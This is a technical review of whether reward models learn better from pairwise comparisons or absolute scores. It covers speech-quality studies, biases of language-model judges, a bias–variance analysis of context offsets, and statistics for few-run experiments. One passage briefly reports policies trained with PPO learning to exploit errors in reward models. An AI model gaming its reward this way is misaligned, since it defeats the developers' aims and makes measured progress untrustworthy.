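An ordering of the steps is not enough for the search, because it combines the reward model's predictions with totals of 1s and −1s. The predictions also need a fixed zero and scale, and Bradley–Terry training normally does not set either one. The researchers set both by limiting the model's output to between −1 and 1, which makes the loss on a pair lowest when the better step scores 1 and the worse one −1.

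Comparisons also did better in other work on math steps. Lee and colleagues ran their own tree-search test and got more correct answers with binary choices than with pointwise regression, using two kinds of reward model. They also compared the formulations on fixed representations of chatbot answers, where the better one depended on how many answers each prompt had. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2025) found that models trained with a comparative loss beat models trained to classify individual steps. Because the baseline was classification, this result provides little evidence about squared error.

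### Speech quality

Speech researchers usually measure quality with a mean opinion score, the average rating that listeners give a recording. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired recordings and labeled the one with the higher score as better. Starting from the same audio language model, they trained one model on the pairs with a regular Bradley–Terry loss and another on the scores with squared error. They trained on five datasets and used a sixth only for testing. The table shows how often each model gave the better recording the higher score.

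| Test data | Bradley–Terry | Squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | 85.7 | 82.8 | 2.9 |
| NISQA | 83.9 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| SingMOS | 74.8 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| SOMOS | 76.8 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| TMHINT-QI | 81.1 | 79.4 | 1.7 |
| VMC'23 (not used in training) | 77.7 | 72.2 | 5.5 |
| All pairs | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 |

The Bradley–Terry model is ahead on every dataset, and its lead is largest on the unfamiliar one. The researchers think this is because the datasets use different rating standards. If listeners in one study give every recording half a point more than listeners in another would, a regression model has to learn to identify which study a recording came from to fit both sets of scores, which doesn't help it score a recording from a new study. A pair always contains two recordings from the same dataset, so the half point cancels. In effect, the dataset is the context and its rating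 standard is a context offset.

If this explanation is right, difference regression should also have done well, and ordinary regression might have too if each dataset's average score were subtracted first. Cao and colleagues tried neither, so the benefit could have come from removing the offsets rather than from the Bradley–Terry loss.

Bradley–Terry's lead also depended on the model. In a version where the model described the recording's noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness before scoring it, Bradley–Terry training reached 78.8% and squared error 77.0%, narrowing the gap from 4.2 points to 1.8. On SOMOS and TMHINT-QI, the two losses were within 0.1 points of each other.

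The test favored comparisons because it checked only the order of two recordings, which is what the Bradley–Terry loss trains a model to predict. A squared-error model that predicts 3.4 and 3.5 for recordings with scores of 3.5 and 3.4 has almost no squared error but puts the pair in the wrong order. Both models also made one pass through the data with the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues used two passes for regression and one for Bradley–Terry, so equal settings may have hurt the regression model's results.

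### When a language model does the judging

Many developers now get their labels from a language model instead of people. They can ask it to score each answer or to pick the better of two, and each method has its own biases.

Language-model judges are more sensitive to style when they choose between two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of chatbot answers both ways. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts unchanged, and had the models judge again. The judgment flipped in about 35% of cases when the models chose between answers and in about 9% when they scored them separately.

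The researchers also gave the judges pairs of answers that were equally good by design, since both followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt.

| Judge | Flips when choosing | Flips when scoring | Ties when choosing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
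| Qwen2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges could declare a tie when choosing but rarely did.

A judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip, so a low number of flips doesn't prove that scoring works. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Rewriting these answers to sound assertive made the two larger judges much worse at choosing the compliant answer, especially when the other answer broke only one or two instructions, but their scores stayed about as accurate as before. The case for scoring is therefore fairly strong when checking whether an answer follows instructions. However, the study covered only that criterion, and its judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models.

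Forced choices can also be unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the models had to pick a winner, their choice often changed on a second judgment for many questions with almost no difference in score. If a developer records each choice once and trains a reward model on it, the training data won't show which labels are near-random and which are firm.

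Many judges also favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to ask the judge about both orders and combine the results. This doubles the number of judge calls.

Scoring has its own position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges given a written list of possible scores tend to prefer certain positions in the list, with some favoring the first option and others the last. When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Averaging over just a few random orders reduces the error for most models. According to work cited in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, scoring is also easier to fool than comparison when text is written specifically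 to get a high mark.

Judges that score also tend to give similar scores. In an earlier study of academic papers, most scores were 6 or 7, and comparing papers picked out more highly cited ones than scoring did. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked language-model reviews against human scores and attributed the advantage of comparing to where the scores fell on the scale. The advantage disappeared after an adjustment for each method's base rate, which suggests that scoring ranked the papers about as well as comparing did. A developer who only needs to rank answers may therefore lose little by asking for scores, as long as the scores are fine enough to avoid ties.

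## Why does neither formulation win everywhere?

Pointwise regression and difference regression make different mistakes, even when they learn from the same numerical labels, and which mistake is worse depends on the task. Pointwise regression can go wrong when some contexts have higher rewards than others for reasons the model can't represent. Difference regression ignores those shifts, but it also discards the information in the absolute levels, which can make its estimates much noisier.

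Lee and colleagues analyzed this trade-off in September 2026. Because they gave both losses the same data, differences between raters or kinds of label can't explain the result.

### Rewards with a context offset

A dataset has n randomly drawn contexts and m actions per context, so it has N = nm labels. For a chatbot, a context is a prompt and an action is an answer. A fixed rule, called the behavior policy, picks the actions. Each label is the true reward plus random noise with variance at most σ².

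The main assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Here x is the context and a is the action. The model can represent f, but the context offset b can be any function of x, even one the model can't represent. For example, a grader might give every answer to a poetry prompt two points more than a comparable answer to a coding prompt. The offset is the same for all actions in a context, so the best action under f is also the best under r.

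After training, a policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward in each context. Lee and colleagues bound its regret in terms of the centered error. To compute this, they subtract the average prediction error in each context from the individual errors, then square and average the results. The subtraction removes any error shared by all the actions in a context, which wouldn't change the policy's choice anyway.

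If the centered squared error is at most γ², the regret is at most 2γ√(C − 1), where C measures how well the data cover the actions. In each context, the candidate actions are those that at least one function available to the model would rank first. C is the average over contexts of 1/p, where p is the behavior policy's probability of picking its least likely candidate. With four equally likely actions, C is 4 and the regret is at most about 3.5γ. If the policy never picks some candidate, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

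### When absolute levels mislead

Suppose each action has one feature, and the model predicts reward as a straight line in that feature.

| Context | Feature | Reward | Pointwise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 8.8 |
| A | 2 | 9 | 6.6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |

Within each context, raising the feature by 1 raises the reward by 1. But context A has an offset of 7 and context B has an offset of −1, so the rewards fall from A to B. Pointwise least squares with an intercept therefore gives a slope of −2.2, which leads to choosing the worse action in both contexts. This line has a mean squared error of 3.2, while the best line with the correct slope of 1 has an error of 16, so minimizing the pointwise loss produces the wrong slope. More labels of the same kind would not correct the slope.

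In both contexts, the feature gap and the reward gap are each 1, so difference regression fits a slope of 1 with no error and picks the better action each time.

Pointwise regression would also find the correct slope if the model had a separate intercept for each context. When every context has the same number of actions, this is the same method as difference regression. The advantage of differencing therefore comes from removing each context's offset rather than from using pairs.

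An offset does harm only if it is correlated with what the model uses to tell actions apart. Lee and colleagues prove this kind of failure with an example that has two equally common contexts and two actions. Scaled so that rewards lie between 0 and 8, it looks like this:

| | Reward in context 1 | Reward in context 2 | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | 7 (25% of labels) | 1 (75% of labels) | 2.5 |
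| Worse action | 6 (75% of labels) | 0 (25% of labels) | 4.5 |

The better action earns one point more than the other in both contexts, but its average reward is lower because the behavior policy tries it mostly in the context where all rewards are low. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose the regression can select only one of two functions. The first has the correct gap, assigning 1 to the better action and 0 to the worse, and the second assigns their observed averages, 2.5 and 4.5. The mean squared error is 18 for the first function and 6.75 for the second. With 100 sampled contexts, pointwise regression selects the second function, and so the worse action, with a probability of at least 99.98%. Taking more actions in each context doesn't fix this. Difference regression selects the first function as soon as one context includes both actions.

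If the behavior policy had tried both actions equally often in both contexts, the actions' averages would have been 4 and 3, in the right order. The offset would have been just as large, but it wouldn't have changed the ranking.

This failure also requires large pointwise errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing pointwise squared error lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. In the two-action example, the fitted function's typical error is 2.6 points (the square root of 6.75), while the gap between the actions is only 1. A pointwise model whose errors were much smaller than the gaps would rank the actions correctly.

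### When differences show too little

In the reverse case, all the actions in a context share the same feature value. Suppose both actions in context A have a feature value of 1 and rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, and both in context B have a feature value of 3 and rewards of 2.9 and 3.1. There is no offset, and the small reward gaps within each context are noise. The feature gaps are zero, so every slope has the same difference loss. Pointwise regression uses the rise in reward from about 1 to about 3 between contexts and finds a slope of 1. If a new context has actions with feature values of 1 and 3, pointwise regression picks the right one, but difference regression has no basis for choosing.

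Real data usually lie between these extremes. Suppose the feature values are 1.0 and 1.1 in context A, and 3.0 and 3.1 in context B. The true slope is 1, and each label has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the slope estimate is 0.25 for pointwise regression and 5 for difference regression, because only 1/400 of the variation in the feature is within contexts. Adding an offset to both rewards in context A lowers the average pointwise slope estimate by about half the offset but does not change the differences within each context. The table shows how often each method gets the sign of the slope right.

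| Offset in context A | Pointwise, 4 labels | Difference, 4 labels | Pointwise, 400 labels | Difference, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% | 58% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 58% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 3 | 2% | 58% | Under 0.1% | 98% |

Neither formulation wins everywhere because there is a trade-off between bias and variance. The offset biases pointwise regression, and this error remains however much data there is. Difference regression avoids that bias but has a much larger variance, which is error from noise in a limited sample. More labels reduce only the variance, so they help difference regression more. An offset of 1 makes the pointwise slope inaccurate but doesn't affect the choice, because the slope keeps its sign.

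Social scientists face the same trade-off with panel data, which are repeated measurements of the same people or countries. A method called fixed effects gives each country its own intercept, which removes lasting differences between countries. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) warns that when a variable changes slowly, this can also remove much of the signal and leave mostly measurement error. A relationship that disappears under fixed effects may therefore still be real. Intermediate methods, called random effects, let the intercepts vary but keep them close to a common value. *Understanding Spatial Regression Models from a Weighting Perspective in an Observational Study* (2025) shows that as the intercepts get more freedom, bias tends to fall and variance rises.

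### The bounds for a finite list of functions

Lee and colleagues first consider a model that picks one function from a list of K. No function on the list has a value larger than F in size, and no label is larger than R. Let ε be the misspecification error, which is the smallest mean squared error that any function on the list achieves against the true reward. Each of the following upper bounds on the centered squared error then holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

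- pointwise: 2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/n + 18σ²/N] × log(K/δ)
- difference: (8/3) × [7F²/n + (12σ² + 8FR)/N] × log(2K/δ)

The term 2ε appears only in the pointwise bound. It is large when the functions can't represent the offset, and more data doesn't reduce it. Both bounds contain F²/n, which falls only with more contexts, since extra actions in familiar contexts may reveal little about new ones. The FR term reflects the size of the labels, which can be much larger than F if the offsets are large. Extra actions per context reduce this term for difference regression but not for pointwise regression. Label noise, σ², averages out over all N labels in both bounds.

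Suppose F is 1, R is 10, σ is 1, and there are 1,000 functions and 1,000 contexts. With δ at 5%, the bounds are:

| Actions per context | Pointwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 + 2ε | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 + 2ε | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.62 + 2ε | 0.22 |

If an offset has a standard deviation of 2 and no function can fit any of it, ε is 4 and the pointwise bound rises by 8. The centered squared error can't exceed 4 here, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Without misspecification, the pointwise bound is lower when there are only two actions per context. That comparison depends on the exact constants, which the proof doesn't minimize, so it is only weak evidence about which method has the smaller error.

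### The bounds for linear models

For a linear model, which predicts a weighted sum of d features, the trade-off is clearer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- pointwise: ε + εₓd/n + ε_z d/n² + (εₐ + σ²)d/N + R²α²d/N²
- difference: σ²k/N + R²β²k/N²

| Symbol | Meaning | Bound it appears in |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Mean squared error of the best linear model | Pointwise |
| εₓ | Effect of that model's errors that varies from context to context | Pointwise |
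| εₐ | Effect of its errors that varies between actions in a context | Pointwise |
| ε_z | Largest effect of its error on any single item | Pointwise |
| d | Number of features | Pointwise |
| k | Number of independent feature directions that vary within contexts, at most d | Difference |
| α | How far the most unusual item stands out from the rest | Pointwise |
| β | How far the most unusual pair stands out from the rest | Difference |

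Only the pointwise bound has misspecification terms. If the linear model can represent the true reward exactly, these terms are zero, and only the noise terms and the terms with α and β remain.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues prove a sharper pointwise bound for this case, which replaces d with a number that is never larger than k. Comparing the original noise terms is therefore misleading here, because difference regression looks at least as good only since k is at most d. Roughly, the new number counts each feature only by the share of its variation that is within contexts. If that share is 1% for every feature, the main noise term for pointwise regression is 1% of the one for difference regression. The share was 1/400 in the four-label example, so the standard errors differed by a factor of 20, the square root of 400.

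The terms with α and β can favor either method. Suppose a feature is 1 for a common action and 2 for an action that the behavior policy picks 1% of the time. Then α² is 3.9 and β² is 50.5, because pairs with both actions are rare and each strongly influences the fit. Now suppose one feature marks a kind of context that occurs 1% of the time, and another is equally often −1 and 1 among the actions. Then α² is 50.5 and β² is 2, because the context feature cancels in every pair. These terms shrink with the square of the number of labels, so they matter mostly in small datasets.

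Differencing removes only errors that all the actions in a context share. If a grader gives extra points to long answers in a way the model can't represent, the extra points remain in the difference between a long answer and a short one. Lee and colleagues also prove that without the offset assumption, no method can avoid this problem in the worst case. Every learning method has tasks where its regret is at least of order √(Cε) + R√(C log K / N), and the first term doesn't shrink with more data.

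### A simulation with both effects

The researchers tested the trade-off in a simulation that let them control the offset and the within-context variation separately. The eight possible actions were the corners of a cube. Within each context, an action's true value depended only on which of two opposite faces it was on, and the better face varied by context. The behavior policy favored one face in each context and picked from the other with a set cross-face probability. Each dataset had 200 contexts with eight actions each, and the results are averaged over eight versions of the problem, with 20 datasets per version.

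The table shows the regret of pointwise regression minus the regret of difference regression. Negative numbers mean pointwise regression did better. The offset is measured relative to the typical size of the true values, which is 1.

| Offset | Cross-face probability 0 | Probability 0.02 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0033 | 0.0000 |
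| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0157 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0592 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.1978 | +0.0045 |

At a cross-face probability of 0.02, the difference between the two methods moves from −0.0040 (95% interval ±0.0005) at an offset of 0 to +0.0188 (±0.0050) at an offset of 0.5. Neither interval includes zero, so the reversal is real. The methods are about equal at an offset of 0.25.

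A policy that guessed the face at random would have a regret of about 0.84. Difference regression does no better than this when the behavior policy never crosses to the other face. When the probability of crossing is 0.02, only about 15% of contexts include both faces, yet the regret of difference regression is already within 0.004 of that of pointwise regression, a gap equal to half a percent of the regret from guessing. With an offset of 2, pointwise regression has the higher regret by 0.25, or about 30% of the regret from guessing. In this simulation, then, using difference regression when pointwise regression would have been better adds very little regret as long as a few contexts contain informative pairs, while the opposite mistake can add much more. With far fewer or much noisier labels, differencing would probably add more regret than it does here.

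The offset is high in contexts where one of the model's features also tends to be high. This biases pointwise regression here, because it attributes part of the offset to that feature. At a cross-face probability of 0.5, the offset and the feature are uncorrelated, and the two methods are nearly equal even with an offset of 2.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues kept the behavior policy the same and changed which property of the actions determined their value. When value depended on a property that varied freely within contexts, both methods had a regret of 0.0003. As value came to depend more on the property that rarely varied, pointwise regression had the lower regret. The actions in a context therefore have to vary in the property that determines their value, not just vary a lot. For example, comparing twenty correct answers to a math question, all worded differently, reveals nothing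 about how much correctness is worth.

### Tests with language models

The researchers also compared the two losses on real chatbot answers. They collected 1,000 prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write 1,000 answers to each. They turned each answer into 3,072 numbers by averaging the model's internal state over the text. They then trained linear models on 800 of the prompts to predict reward from these numbers, using an existing reward model's scores as the "true" rewards. Each linear model picked one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and three reward models.

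Difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models when each training prompt had 64 or more labeled answers. With 512 answers per prompt, its regret was 9.7% and 13.0% lower for two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 and 24.0% lower for ArmoRM.

One likely reason the number of answers matters is that taking differences between scores leaves one fewer number per prompt. Two scored answers give only one difference, so half of the numbers are lost. With 64 answers, the loss is less than 2%. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect from others.

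It is also unclear where the offsets came from. The largest improvement was with ArmoRM, which builds its score from predicted absolute ratings. One might have expected the largest offsets in the Skywork models instead, because they learned from preference pairs and Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of each prompt arbitrary. Some offsets may come from the prompts themselves, since some questions are easier to answer well.

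Few datasets of human ratings have close to 64 answers per prompt. HelpSteer2, for example, has two. The result is therefore most relevant when a program or another model does the scoring. The experiment also used the exact true reward scores as labels, so it provides little evidence about how the methods compare when labels are noisy.

In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models to score steps in solutions to competition math problems, using either squared error on the steps' Q-values or a logistic loss on pairs made from those values. The models then guided a small search on 100 test problems.

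| Model that scored the steps | Solved with pointwise regression | Solved with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

The gaps are one problem and three problems, and they come from a single search seed, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion. The pairs also recorded only which step was better, not by how much, so the experiment did not test difference regression.

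*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) provides some further evidence that pairwise training works better for judging math steps. It compares two versions of the same model, fine-tuned on identical correct and incorrect steps, one with a pairwise loss and the other with a pointwise loss. The pairwise version accepted fewer incorrect steps. But the pointwise version classified steps as correct or incorrect, so this comparison doesn't test squared error on numerical scores either.

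### How much of the mixed record this explains

Offsets are a good explanation for the speech results of Cao and colleagues, where each dataset had its own rating standard. They may also explain part of the advantage of pairs in rStar-Math. On an easy problem, most steps lead to a correct answer and have high Q-values, while on a hard problem even good steps have low ones. The problem's difficulty is therefore an offset that all its candidate steps share. However, a language model reads the problem before scoring a step, so it can learn to predict some of the difficulty, and only the errors in that prediction hurt pointwise training.

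The theory doesn't explain why comparisons won on the robotics tasks in 2017. The clips in a pair could come from different situations, so they had no shared context whose offset would cancel. A more likely cause is the uneven scale of the rewards, which differencing doesn't fix.

The theory has other limits, even for language models. Most of its results are upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The two-action example proves an actual gap, but the researchers designed it to make pointwise regression fail. They also leave open whether rewards in real language-model tasks are the sum of a learnable part and an offset.

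Most developers who train on pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss, which the theorems don't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that offsets cancel under this loss too. The variance may behave differently, because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores the size of the gap between two scores and gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Lee and colleagues leave to future work whether the same trade-off holds for logistic losses.

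The theorems also assume that every item has a numerical label. People make different errors when they choose between two answers than when they score each one, and the theory doesn't account for that difference. It therefore can't explain the near-tie on HelpSteer2-Preference, where one model learned from ratings and the other from choices.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem explains little

A more general explanation for mixed results is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. It implies that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

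*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with a person who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. Whatever rule the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time.

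This result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight, which makes the past useless for predicting the future. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general calculation. If a function can take k possible values at each input and all functions are equally likely, each value still has probability 1/k at any input outside the training data, however large the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging in this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

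Under that assumption, pointwise regression, difference regression, and a method that deliberately picked the model with the worst results on held-out data would all be equally good. The tasks in these experiments don't fit that assumption, since both formulations often do far better than chance on them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

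The simple version of the theorem also counts each prediction as right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may not hold for other losses. For example, if every label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while always predicting 1 has an average of 0.5. The first method is better even though there is nothing to learn.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that the theorems show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, not that all problems should be weighted equally. This applies to pointwise and difference regression, but it doesn't identify which problems suit each one. Lee and colleagues' analysis identifies them, at least for squared error, by relating the two methods' errors to offsets and to variation within contexts.

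Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim, that any method based on data alone fails in some situation where another method would succeed. The small examples with contexts A and B are such situations, one for each method. But situations like these might never come up in practice. The no-free-lunch theorem would still be true if comparisons had worked better in every experiment since 2017, so it can't explain why they didn't.

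## How can one tell whether a difference is real?

Many of the tests described so far used three to five runs per task, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. More runs don't make a comparison fair if one method had more labels or tuning. Benchmark accuracy is easier to measure than the quality of a trained policy. It is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

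### What to hold equal

An ideal test changes only whether the reward is learned from comparisons or from absolute scores. Both sides use the same items, reward model size, amount of tuning and algorithm for training the policy. They also get the same amount of labeling, but there are several ways to measure that, and the choice of measure can change which side wins.

Volunteers in the study by White and colleagues gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. If the items are close in quality and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.1 in Bradley–Terry reward units, one comparison provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about a reward gap, and one score provides 1/(4 × 1.1²), or 0.207.

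| What both sides get | Information from comparisons | Information from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 25.0 | 20.7 |
| 100 items to look at | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 10 minutes of labeling | 21.8 | 28.9 |

Comparisons do better when both methods get equal numbers of labels, and scores do better by the other two measures. Equal time is usually the fairest choice when people do the labeling, since their time is a large part of the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. They had a similar problem when choosing clip length, because longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

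Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose that retraining the same model changes its benchmark score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of three tries will then score about 0.25 points above a typical try, and the best of ten about 0.46 points above. A method given ten tries will therefore appear about 0.2 points better than an equally good method given three. Researchers can avoid this by giving both methods the same number of tries, choosing the best try on one set of data and reporting its score on another.

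The timing of measurement also matters. Some researchers report the best score during training and others the final one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) rescored an Atari agent called DER using the method that CURL's developers had used for their rival agent. DER scored far higher than CURL, although CURL was ahead in the published figures.

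Comparing final ratings instead of peak ratings also reversed a result in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges to pick the better of two drafts. A policy trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at a rating of 803 but finished at 501. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge had a lower peak but finished at 542. Researchers need to decide before the experiment whether to compare peak or final ratings.

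Reward models that perform equally well in one use can differ in another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model and two alternatives did about equally well at picking the best of several answers. When the researchers used them to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, results with the two alternatives quickly got worse as the policies learned to exploit errors in those reward models.

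### Runs on a single task

Two runs of the same method can produce very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and lists the causes of the variation, including the network's random starting values, the agent's exploration and even small inconsistencies in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

An exact permutation test shows how strong the evidence from a few runs can be. Suppose three runs that learn from comparisons get results of 10, 12 and 15, and three that learn from absolute scores get 4, 6 and 9. If the choice of method made no difference, all 20 ways of dividing these six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only one puts the three highest in the comparison group, so the probability of that split is 1/20. A two-sided test also counts the split that puts the three highest in the absolute-score group, which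 doubles the probability to 0.10.

| Runs on each side | Ways to divide them | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The 2017 experiments had at most three runs per curve, so no difference on a single Atari game could have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in this test. A t-test can give smaller p-values with three runs, but it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that.

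A p-value also doesn't show how large a difference is. Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into significant and not significant, because a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there is no effect, and with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. They prefer confidence intervals. Suppose five runs that learn from comparisons average 80 and five that learn from scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(10²/5 + 10²/5), or 6.3, and the 95% interval based on Student's t-distribution runs from −5 to 25. So comparisons might be much better or slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation, researchers need about 17 runs in each group.

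The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between samples. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default because it doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve, and illustrates it with 30 runs. With three runs, only ten different samples are possible, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow even when they pooled 26 games. For a single task with few runs, a t-interval is probably better unless one run is very different from the rest.

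Pairing can narrow the interval without more runs. Each pair has one run per formulation, and both runs share the same clips and starting network. If the scores within a pair correlate at 0.8, the margin of error in the example falls from 14.6 points to 7.9. The permutation test then swaps the two labels within each pair. Five pairs give only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.06. With six pairs, it is 0.03.

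Using the same random seed for both methods pairs their runs only weakly, because two policies that receive different rewards soon behave differently. Agarwal and colleagues note that a fixed seed doesn't control every source of randomness, and that one algorithm may do better on particular seeds.

Training runs that share a dataset are not independent. Suppose the final score varies with a standard deviation of 6 between sets of labels, and 8 between training runs on the same labels. The mean of ten runs on one dataset appears to have a standard error of 8/√10, or 2.5. But all ten runs share whatever was unusual about the labels, so the real standard error is √(6² + 8²/10), or 6.5. Two runs on each of five datasets would reduce it to 3.7 with the same amount of training.

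### Results from several tasks

With several tasks, the simplest method is the sign test, which counts wins. If the two formulations were equally good, each would win a given game with probability 1/2. The chance that one of them wins all seven games would then be 2/2⁷, or 0.016, and the chance of a result at least as lopsided as 6 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷, or 0.125. A single loss in seven is therefore enough to make the result inconclusive.

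A sign test treats each task as a coin toss, and the tosses have to be independent. In rStar-Math, the reward model trained on pairs beat the one trained with squared error on all seven math benchmarks, which would give a p-value of 0.016. But all seven results came from the same two models, so one lucky training run could have decided all of them. The six wins out of six for pairs in speech quality have the same weakness. In Atari and robotics, each task needs its own training runs, so the results are closer to independent.

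An average difference near zero can mean that the two formulations perform equally well everywhere, or that each does much better on some tasks. In the tests by Baur and colleagues, comparisons led by 18, 21 and 18 points in the three grid worlds and trailed by 25, 8 and 9 points in the three control tasks. The average difference across the six tasks is 2.6 points, but the average size of the gap, ignoring which formulation led, is 16.5 points.

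Statisticians call it an interaction when a method's effect depends on the task. One can test for it by subtracting the average difference from each task's difference, squaring the result, dividing by the squared standard error and adding up the results for all tasks. With six tasks and no interaction, the total should be around five. If each of these six differences had a standard error of 10 points, the total would be 18.2 and the p-value 0.003. With a standard error of 17 points, which the noise in two related grid tests suggests, the total would be 6.3 and the p-value 0.28. The apparently clear split between grids and control tasks could therefore be mostly noise.

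The interaction test needs repeated runs on every task, because with one run per method a real reversal can't be distinguished from chance. A significant result shows only that the size of the difference varies between tasks. To show that the winner changes, researchers need at least one task where the whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero and another where it is below. The 2017 conclusion about Atari is that the winner changes, and two or three runs per game can't support it.

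For more than two methods there is the Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman introduced in 1937. It ranks the methods within each task and compares their average ranks. With k methods, N tasks and average ranks R, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4)

which is larger when the average ranks are further apart. The final returns that Kharyal and colleagues reported for five methods on six tasks give these ranks:

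| Method | Labels | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | Ratings | 1.17 | 1 and 2 |
| SURF | Comparisons | 3.25 | 2 and 4.5 |
| Class loss | Ratings | 3.42 | 1 and 5 |
| QPA | Comparisons | 3.50 | 2 and 5 |
| PEBBLE | Comparisons | 3.67 | 2 and 5 |

The Friedman statistic is 10.3, with a p-value of about 0.035. The whole effect comes from R4, since the other four methods have nearly equal averages. The class loss ranks in the middle on average, although it ranks first on one task and last on two. The test treats that variation as noise, so it can't detect an interaction.

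Testing each task separately makes a false positive more likely. With seven games and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two remedies described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.007 for seven games. A comparison of five runs against five can't meet this threshold, even if every run on one side beats every run on the other, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

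The other remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The usual procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 2 × 0.05/7, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Two games with p-values of 0.008 would both count, because the second is below 0.014.

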